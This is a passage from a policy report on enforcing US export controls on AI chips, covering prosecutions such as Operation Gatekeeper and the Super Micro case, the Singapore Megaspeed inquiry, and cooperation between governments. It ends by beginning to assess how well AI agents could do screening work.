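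Agents can interview a willing witness or search the government's own files without a judge's approval. BIS or a grand jury can subpoena bank or shipping records from a company if the records are relevant to an investigation. Agents normally need a warrant to search an office or a seized phone, and a judge issues one only if they show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

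Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips through companies in Texas and elsewhere, used several of these tools. Fox's account begins on 10 May 2025, when agents interviewed a representative of an American logistics company. The representative told them about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 on the way, and had photographs of Nvidia products in earlier shipments.

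Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels reading "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. When the agent asked why, one of the men said it was for "export purposes". BIS then detained the goods, worth about $30 million.

That month, agents also searched the government's electronic export filings for the shipping company due to receive the pallets. Since March, the company had been reporting shipments of "adapters" to a freight facility near Toronto airport, with a note that they needed no licence. The listed exporter's address was a shared office where nobody had heard of the exporter. A bill of lading from March named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of one shipment. The government had therefore held useful data for two months before the first search that Fox describes. A screening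 program might have flagged those filings in March, but it would have had to distinguish them from those of the many honest companies that send adapters to Canada.

The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return, but insisted on inspecting the goods first. On 27 May six inspectors arrived with an inventory that listed 91 H200 boards, and the money was paid afterwards. Agents had received the inspectors' names in advance, and these matched a list that Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia technology company, had sent to a group chat.

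The chat is central to the charge against Yuan. One member asked him to make sure the inspectors didn't mention "[our] end in China", and he replied "Alright". After BIS had detained the goods, members discussed paperwork that would make Yuan's company look like the customer. Yuan pointed out that the dates didn't fit and the authorities would have doubts.

An employee of the company was also working with the agents. The employee sent them photographs of a separate shipment of 85 A100s and handed over the Nvidia labels that one of the alleged conspirators had asked to have removed. Fox writes that the witness has no criminal record and is not cooperating for money or leniency. The witness is applying for permanent residency in the United States, which a defence lawyer would probably bring up at trial.

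Some messages could also help the defence. On 28 May, Yuan asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and said the group needed to work out its answer "based on the facts". Prosecutors could present this as the start of a cover story, but a jury might see a man who didn't know whose chips they were. The Wire China reported that Yuan and a second defendant, Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty.

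Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison on a charge of conspiring to violate the export-control law. In a separate *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025) accused Gong of conspiracy and smuggling, which carry a maximum of 10 years. A Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty when the US Department of Justice announced the operation in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* in December 2025. Whether Yuan and Gong are guilty is still for a jury to decide.

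### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution involves servers from a US manufacturer that prosecutors don't name but news reports identify as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

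Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, known in the indictment as Company-1, order servers that were meant for buyers in China. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants and executives of Company-1 allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the final user.

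The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Its figure for diverted goods is at least $510 million, which covers only late April to mid-May 2025. News reports often give the $2.5 billion purchase total as the value of the diverted goods instead.

The $510 million in those three weeks works out to $170 million a week, compared with an average of about $24 million a week for Company-1's purchases over the two years. The rush came just before 15 May, when exporters would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which the writer offers to ship 512 B200s and adds, "Let us run fast before May 13!" An analyst watching trade data could have noticed the surge, but the surge alone would not have shown that anyone was smuggling, because honest buyers also stock up before a new rule.

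In August 2025 the manufacturer sent auditors to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the real ones were already in China and that the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Justice Department says thousands of replicas were staged over the whole scheme.

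The replicas were allegedly used again that December, when the Commerce Department planned its own end-use check. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the check as a post-shipment verification. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto the replicas. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say what the inspectors concluded.

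The messages are the main evidence of what Liaw knew. An executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." According to the indictment, Liaw tried to calm the executive and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more smuggling arrests. He replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors allege, carried on. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If a jury accepts this account, he could hardly claim that he did not know such shipments were illegal, but he could still argue that he believed his own were legal.

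Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that a court filing showed the plea the next day. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Three of his four counts match the March charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. The fourth is conspiring to obstruct justice. The plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask.

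Sun's promise may help the government more than his conviction. A jury can't normally treat one conspirator's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty, but it can hear him describe what they did together. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers would point out that he has a strong reason to please prosecutors, since his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan, where prosecutors have separately indicted nine people over other servers.

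### What other data would have shown

If the allegations are true, the manufacturer's auditors produced a count that was precise but useless. Several methods that governments and researchers have proposed for tracking chips would have worked better, though none would have completed the legal case.

| Kind of data | What it could have shown | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Export declarations | one buyer taking billions of dollars of servers, with a surge in spring 2025 | whether the buyer kept them |
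| Company registers and satellite images | whether Company-1 had a data centre large enough to use them | what was in the warehouse |
| Register of serial numbers | a conflict, if the same number also appeared in China | whether a sticker belonged to the machine under it |
| Delay-based location check | no signed reply from the warehouse | whether the servers were in China or just unplugged |
| Power meter | a warehouse using almost no electricity | the same |
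| Messages and camera footage | who staged the dummies, and why | little, once investigators had them |

The location check and the power meter are weak here because Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers switched off. But leaving billions of dollars of scarce chips in boxes for months is odd, and getting no signal from any of them would have justified a closer look.

That closer look could have been quick. If half of the 2,107 servers were dummies, an auditor who picked five at random and switched them on would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. If all were dummies, testing one would have been enough. The test works only if the auditor chooses the machines, since a smuggler could keep a few real servers for visitors, and also checks which chips are inside.

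A licence requirement would have given BIS an earlier chance to ask questions. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An application for $2.5 billion of servers would have drawn attention, but it would have been based on the same kind of false end-user records that allegedly satisfied the manufacturer.

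### How the other cases began

The Tampa case involves far less money. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the payments from China at $3.89 million. In November 2025, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. The Edge Singapore reports that 400 A100s allegedly reached China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement disrupted two more.

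A program that compares export declarations with company registers could find mismatches such as a property firm buying AI chips. None of these accounts identifies what led agents to Janford, whether such a program or something else. Agents stopped the last two shipments, so they must have learned about the group while it was still operating.

The newest case has the same gap. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on three counts. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China, and an FBI official alleged that he had sold them to the Chinese government. Dennis reports that the route ran through Kuala Lumpur and that $176 million moved by wire. The FBI official thanked partners in government and the private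 sector. The private-sector partners may include a supplier or bank that reported Lui, but they could equally be companies that answered subpoenas.

An earlier Los Angeles case shows how useful payment records can be. In August 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of two people linked to the company ALX Solutions. According to the complaint quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the declared buyers in Singapore and Malaysia had never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China had, including one that sent $1 million. An agency that held both customs declarations and bank records could automatically check whether the declared buyer was the one who paid. Agents also seized phones that allegedly contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the law, which would add evidence of intent to the unusual payment pattern.

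| Case | What started it | Evidence that stands out | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | not disclosed | messages, camera footage | one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Houston | unclear; the first dated step in Fox's account is an interview | undercover agent, inside witness, group chat | guilty pleas by Hsu and his company; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
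| Tampa | not disclosed | payments, a buyer with no property business | four people charged |
| Lui | not disclosed | shipping papers, payments | charged |

The Houston investigation may have begun with a seizure. Particle.news' *DOJ Secures AI-Chip Smuggling Plea* mentions one in Atlanta in February 2025, three months before the warehouse interview. Agents could have traced those goods to their buyer, but that is a guess.

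Data analysis may have played a part that the public record doesn't mention. A complaint only has to establish probable cause, and Fox states that his leaves out much of what investigators know. Agencies also have good reason to protect an informant or a screening method they want to use again. Still, the public evidence in these cases consists largely of witnesses, messages, payments and physical goods. Where it includes data searches, agents mainly used them to confirm or extend what they already suspected.

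### Evidence that a judge keeps out

EconoTimes mentions a decision "excluding key evidence" in one of five chip prosecutions it reviewed, but does not identify the case, the evidence or the judge's reason. The reason would be the most useful detail, and readers can't infer it without knowing what was excluded, because a judge may exclude a confession, a phone or a shipping record for entirely different reasons.

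A better-documented ruling comes from a different kind of AI case, the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco suppressed statements he had made to the FBI. According to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025), agents had questioned Ding for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle after serving a search warrant, without properly warning him of his right to remain silent and to have a lawyer. US law requires that warning before questioning someone in custody. Courthouse News' *Jury won't hear statements given to officers* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the idea that agents could avoid this duty simply by telling a suspect he was free.

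The judge excluded Ding's statements but allowed evidence from his phone and computers, because he had given the passwords voluntarily. A jury still convicted him in January 2026. A chip case that depended on one interview would be more likely to fail if a court excluded that interview. Even with better screening software, a court could also exclude evidence that agents found by following messages on an unlawfully seized phone, such as a warehouse they would not otherwise have discovered.

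The Houston prosecution ran into a separate problem when Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to give the defence internal White House communications about allowing Nvidia chips into China. The department had announced the smuggling case on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. In June 2026 Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

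Defence lawyers can use the change of policy, even though it doesn't legalise earlier exports. Jurors may find it hard to see why chips were dangerous in May and acceptable in December, and a defendant may argue that official signals were confusing. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, suggested in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that prosecutors might call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time.

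### Using an algorithm's flag

No judge is known to have approved a warrant in a chip case because a program flagged a shipment. The closest guidance comes from rulings on other imperfect sources. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrant that began with an anonymous letter, because police had confirmed parts of the letter by watching the suspects. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), it held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has done well in controlled tests, unless the defence shows a reason to doubt the dog.

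A screening program could qualify in the same way, but the rarity of smuggling makes that difficult. In the earlier customs example, 90 flags were right and 9,999 were wrong, and no careful judge would call that a fair probability. Courts have refused to set a percentage for probable cause, so it's unclear whether a better screen whose flags are right 31% of the time would be enough.

Agents can improve the odds with ordinary investigation. Suppose they find that a flagged buyer's address is a shared office, which is 20 times as common among diverters as among honest buyers, and that a company in China paid the bill, which is 50 times as common. If the two facts are independent, the odds that the shipment was diverted become

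90/9,999 × 20 × 50 ≈ 9,

or nine to one, a probability of 90%. Both ratios are invented, and an agent would describe the facts to the judge without any such calculation. The flag's contribution was to choose this buyer from a million shipments. By the time anyone applies for a warrant, the agents could leave the flag out and rely on the address and the payment.

Prosecutors would usually have even less reason to mention the risk score at trial. It doesn't show what the defendant did or knew, and a judge could exclude it because jurors might give a computer-generated score too much weight. The underlying shipping and bank records are much better evidence. A witness can explain how the company kept them, and an analyst can summarise thousands of them in a chart that the defence can check.

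Sometimes the program's output would itself be the evidence, for example if prosecutors used power readings to argue that a data centre had trained a model for a banned customer. They would need an expert, and the judge would first decide whether the method was reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. A draft rule that the federal courts' rules committee published in August 2025 would apply similar requirements to machine output offered without an expert.

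A defence lawyer could discredit evidence from the training detectors with little more than Kimpson's finding that two published detectors gave almost opposite results on the same recordings. The delay-based location check would be easier to defend, because its main claim depends on the speed of light and not on a model's training data. Prosecutors would still have to show that the server's clock was accurate and that nobody had copied the chip's key.

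Defence lawyers could also ask for the program's error rates and perhaps its code, which a software vendor may not want to reveal. BIS avoids most of these difficulties if it uses flags only to decide where to look. It can send an inspector or a warning letter based on a flag without asking a judge, and an honest company loses little if the flag is wrong.

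## Decisions by officials and cooperation between governments

BIS can send an inspector abroad without a judge's approval, but an official must decide to send one and the other country must allow the visit. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, is the best-documented case of slow official decisions about a lead. US officials began investigating the company in 2024 but did not move to add it to the Entity List until November 2026.

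### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed after monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by 1 December 2026.

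Meanwhile, in February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service had begun their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check. So for about four months, two friendly governments were investigating the same company separately. Singapore held the declarations made on its territory, and the United States could demand records from the American suppliers.

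The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then left Malaysia. The companies' declarations couldn't show this, so the police asked the United States and other governments for information. They were especially interested in Supermicro, which had given them only limited cooperation. The police raised this with US officials on 7 July 2025 and followed up with the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. By November 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they had received "limited information or assistance".

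In February 2026 the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to charge the former chief executive over the declarations. They issued her a warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

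Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the American records would have changed that result. The Justice Department may have had a good reason to hold them back, since it was preparing its own case against a Supermicro co-founder, whom it charged in March 2026, but it hasn't given any reason. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when a Straits Times reporter asked about cooperation with Singapore, the department pointed to its announcement of the March arrests and the FBI didn't reply.

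The handover from Commerce to Justice is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, summarises a New York Times report that relied mostly on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) gives a fuller timeline. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed BIS officials about the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS head, had given permission. The officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

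If that sequence is right, the inquiry stopped after the lawyer's email, but not necessarily because of it. Agencies often pause an administrative case while prosecutors work on a criminal one, because witness interviews in one can interfere with the other. The emails between the two departments would show who first proposed the transfer and why.

### Seventeen months to a listing

On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the check, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), Bessent said that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify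 as Bessent blames him* (2026) reports that Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. President Trump, who has otherwise defended Lutnick, said Lutnick "might have delayed it".

Officials could list the company without a criminal conviction. BIS's regulations require reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of the Commerce, State, War and Energy departments, with Treasury where appropriate, decides by majority vote whether to add a company. Under that rule, the three departments that Bessent named could have outvoted the other two. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rule that puts a listing into force, which is presumably what Bessent meant by "Commerce has the pen".

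One argument for waiting was that a public listing warns suspects, who may destroy records. Another was that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, though a listing would also have restricted server makers and resellers. A better trade database or a more accurate screen would not have shortened this stage, because the officials involved already knew the company's name.

### Claims that officials held cases back

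The allegations go beyond one company. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported that interference by Lutnick and others had so frustrated Commerce investigators that they began taking cases to the FBI. One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025.

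Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The Commerce Department had said in November that it was "aggressively enforcing its rules". Nvidia says it complied with the controls and is strengthening its safeguards. Prosecutors in criminal smuggling cases have subpoenaed Nvidia but treat it as a witness, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

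The CBS account deserves to be taken seriously, but it isn't proof. Its sources include former officials who may have left on bad terms. An earlier report, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), also cites former officials who allege failures to act, but some of them may be sources for both reports. Cases may have stalled simply because BIS was short of staff and had just lost most of its senior leaders.

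BIS's case files could help distinguish between these explanations. If a staff shortage was the problem, investigations of machine tools or aircraft parts should have slowed in 2025 about as much as investigations of chips. A slowdown only in the chip cases would be harder to explain innocently, particularly if the files contained instructions to wait. An inspector general could make the comparison using the dates when each case opened, last had activity and closed.

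Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks requested Commerce's communications about Nvidia's contacts with the Megaspeed investigators and asked for answers by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). House Democrats are also looking into whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chips, though no investigation has found that they did.

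Lutnick agreed to testify in public on 10 December, pulled out, and then agreed to appear after the chair of the Senate Banking Committee threatened to compel him. He is now due to give a sworn interview in private on 17 December. *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee will make a transcript but hasn't said whether it will publish it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick doesn't come, and that senators have also talked about summoning Nvidia's board members.

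### Checks that need permission

BIS agents have no police powers outside the United States, so they can't force a foreign company to open its server room, and the host government can keep them from visiting at all. The Megaspeed check went ahead because both the company and Singapore agreed to it. Commerce describes it as a visit made in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement, while Singapore calls it a "voluntary" American check that took place on the same day as a police interview.

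BIS can restrict exports to a company whose government refuses to allow a check. It keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose honesty it has been unable to confirm, and exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply them. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, a company goes on that list if its government has held up a check for 60 days, and can go on the Entity List after another 60 days. This gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the visit.

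In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges BIS's visits under an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. This gives BIS access it would not otherwise have, but it requires advance notice. A buyer with weeks to prepare could set up dummy servers, as smugglers allegedly did in the Super Micro case, or borrow real ones for the visit. Checks in China matter more now that BIS can license H200s for buyers there, because the Chinese government decides when BIS officers can inspect those chips.

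Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in regulating some of this trade under its own law. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring anyone who exports, transships or sends high-performance American AI chips through the country to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. A dealer who moves servers containing these chips from Johor to China without telling the authorities is therefore breaking Malaysian law, and Malaysian officers can investigate without enforcing an American rule. BIS still needs Malaysia's cooperation to see the permit records or visit a site.

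Staffing limits how many checks BIS can make abroad. In early 2025, one export control officer based in Singapore still covered Southeast Asia and Australia. At one visit each per week for 50 weeks, BIS's 25 enforcement officials abroad could make 1,250 checks a year, and the 65 it has asked for could make 3,250. Those visits would have to cover every country and every kind of controlled goods, and the officials have other work.

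### When the other country has no matching crime

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 74 AI servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, the case involved about 600. Breaking a US export rule isn't in itself a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors had to charge the nine under other laws.

Singapore has taken the same approach. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says Singapore does not enforce America's export controls. But between February 2025 and July 2026 its prosecutors charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal violation of the US export-control law.

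The penalties may be similar, but the prosecutor has to prove something different. Suppose a dealer in Singapore tells a server maker that 40 servers are for a data centre in Malaysia, but has already promised them to a buyer in Shenzhen. The lie could support a fraud charge. Now suppose the dealer buys the servers honestly, the Malaysian customer goes bankrupt, and the dealer sells them to Shenzhen six months later. BIS could still treat the resale as an unlicensed reexport, but a Singaporean prosecutor would need to find a false statement in the later paperwork.

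This mismatch can also limit extradition and evidence sharing. Countries commonly refuse to extradite people for conduct that isn't a crime under their own law, and many can refuse requests for evidence for the same reason. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, which may help explain why Steven Chang, the Super Micro defendant still at large in Taiwan, hasn't appeared in an American court.

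### A licence requirement for five countries

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 moves part of enforcement to an earlier stage by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. The Commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule also limits remote computing for Chinese customers to 12 million TPP.

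For a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, the licence requirement means that BIS learns the buyer's name before the servers leave, rather than after something has gone wrong. BIS can then refuse the licence or make it conditional on a later visit. The requirement delays honest buyers, but it also forces dishonest ones to lie in an application to the US government, which gives prosecutors another false statement to charge.

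Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. The exemption lets big American cloud companies keep building in Johor while their local competitors wait for approval. One reason for the exemption is that American courts can enforce the rules against a parent company in Seattle much more easily than against one in Kuala Lumpur. But a US address is weak evidence of honesty, since the defendants in the Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles cases include people who bought chips through companies in the United States.

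Having a Chinese parent company removes most of the benefit, because the 2023 headquarters test still requires a licence for the parent's subsidiaries outside China. A California company owned by a private individual is harder to classify because it has no parent company. A week before the rule appeared, a group of senators urged Commerce to deal with smuggling, remote access and the US subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

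In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns governments that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export-control system. Commerce may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

Officials will have to decide what counts as tolerating evasion, and Singapore is a hard case. Servers that worried American officials passed through the country, and its government won't enforce American rules. But it opened an investigation without being asked, and says it spent more than a year requesting American records. Asked whether Washington had helped enough, the prime minister said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." If Singapore can't find out where the chips went without those records,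 it would be hard to justify punishing it for not knowing.

Singapore's response has been conciliatory. On 24 November, hours after the United States moved against Megaspeed, the prime minister said that his government didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls. He said the two countries were working on sharing information and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Straits Times). China called the new rule "economic coercion".

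American statements have left the other governments somewhat unsure of US policy. The rule permits data centres in other countries with a licence, but the day after it took effect, President Trump said that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, "because China will take all of them". He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that build them but gave no details, and said he hadn't briefed his own officials.

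### What pressure and bargaining have obtained

Pressure has worked best when the demand was narrow and the other government knew how to end the penalty. After BIS adopted its 60-day policy in 2022, China's Ministry of Commerce began arranging overdue visits. The ministry only had to let an officer in, and BIS could confirm that it had. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks.

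Malaysia's permit requirement is a less certain example. Malaysia announced it in July 2025, about ten days after reports that Washington was drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that the threat influenced the decision, but Malaysia also had its own reasons to avoid a reputation for smuggling. Sixteen months later the United States imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia anyway, so Malaysia got no visible credit for its concession and has less reason to make another.

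Governments can get things by bargaining that they can't get by threats, such as continuing access to a buyer's records. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that both companies meet security and reporting requirements. The companies accepted these conditions to get the chips, and they have a continuing reason to comply because they will want more later. But the sales put many chips abroad, and BIS has to check that the buyers keep their promises.

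Negotiators can also give up enforcement in exchange for other concessions. When the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The deal may have been good for the American economy, but it reopened the gap in export controls for subsidiaries of listed companies.

| Approach | Main example | What the United States got | What remained open |
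|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow penalty | China and overdue end-use checks, 2022–23 | visits it had been waiting for | China still arranges each visit |
| A threatened restriction | Malaysia, July 2025 | probably a Malaysian permit rule | access to the permit records |
| Chips in return for conditions | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | security and reporting duties | whether the reports are true |
| A general trade deal | the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | access to rare earths | a weaker ownership rule |
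| Blacklisting a company and licensing a country | Megaspeed and Singapore, November 2026 | no finished agreement yet | which records each side will share |

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed Megaspeed with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau in Washington on 12 or 13 November, about a week before the new rule took effect, so the rule alone can't explain the talks. They agreed to keep talking but announced no next steps. Singapore wants American suppliers' records, and the United States wants to know where servers went after Singapore. Each has something the other needs, so the two governments might have reached a deal without a threat.

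### Sharing the records

Governments already exchange some of the relevant records, mostly one request at a time. Customs services that have signed mutual assistance agreements can ask each other about a named company or shipment. Prosecutors use mutual legal assistance, a formal channel for obtaining court-admissible evidence from another country. Police and financial intelligence units also pass on tips, which may help an investigation but often can't be used as evidence at trial.

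These channels only work when somebody already has a suspect. A Malaysian officer can't ask about Teal Harbour, the invented importer from the entity-resolution example, until they notice it. Screening, by contrast, requires governments to regularly exchange records of every AI server shipment so that a program can look for unusual ones.

| Record | Who holds it | How another government can get it now | What routine sharing would require |
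|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and first buyers | chip and server makers | the company's help, or a legal request | a duty on makers to report, and permission to pass the data on |
| Customs declarations | each customs service | a request about a particular case | regular exchange of all AI server shipments |
| Payments | banks | financial intelligence units or a court | agreed grounds for asking, such as a payer who isn't the declared buyer |
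| Remote users | data centre operators | a licence condition, or the host country's law | host-country consent to audits, and privacy rules |

US law also obstructs some of this by keeping export filings and licence applications confidential, although exceptions let the Commerce secretary release them in the national interest. An agreement with Singapore would therefore need a standing decision to release certain fields. Without one, each request would go back to the officials whose discretion is now under investigation.

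Governments could sensibly start by sharing serial numbers, which reveal little about a buyer's business. Suppose BIS sends Malaysian customs the serial numbers of 1,000 servers licensed for one data centre in Johor. If an officer opens a crate of "computer parts" bound for Hong Kong and finds one of those numbers, the officer knows that the server has left its declared site. Smugglers could swap the stickers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case, so officers would also have to read the number stored in the hardware.

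The agreement would have to require both governments to share records. If only foreign records went to Washington, Singapore's police would still have the problem they had in July 2025, when they had suspects but could not get an American supplier's files. The agreement would also need to set a deadline for answering requests and name an office in each country responsible for answering them. The Justice Department would probably insist on being able to withhold records from a live criminal case. If so, the agreement could at least require it to tell its partner that it was withholding records and for how long.

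The two sides would also have to agree on how each may use the data. Singapore might be willing to share a declaration to help BIS decide on a licence, but not to help Congress embarrass a Singaporean bank. American prosecutors would want the right to use the declaration at trial, with a customs officer to certify its origin. If the agreement allowed only intelligence use, they would have to request the declaration again through mutual legal assistance.

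China is unlikely to join such cooperation, so the final shipment of smuggled servers into the country would remain hard to trace. The main evidence available is China's published trade totals, which Epoch AI has already compared with Malaysia's. Malaysian customs could compare those totals with its own declarations and permits to decide which exporters to question, without waiting for an agreement with another government.

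## How much of this work current AI can do

An AI agent could do much of that comparison for Malaysian customs. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which searches to run or tools to use, and bases each step on the results of the last. The agent could read the permits, match them to declarations that spell an exporter's name differently, and draft questions for an officer to send.

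No public test appears to have given an AI agent a chip-smuggling case to work from start to finish, so it is hard to say how well one would do. The best evidence comes from similar tasks in journalism, litigation and anti-money-laundering work, and it mostly covers obtaining data, flagging oddities and identifying those involved. Some of these tests used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores may understate what an agent could do now.

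### Searching and reading

*DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI agents on research across many sources. It builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia, turns parts of them into 144 research questions, and measures how much of each tree an agent's report covers. The score is the geometric mean of breadth (how many of the main directions the report covers) and depth (how far it follows each chain of facts). The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%, about what an agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth would score.

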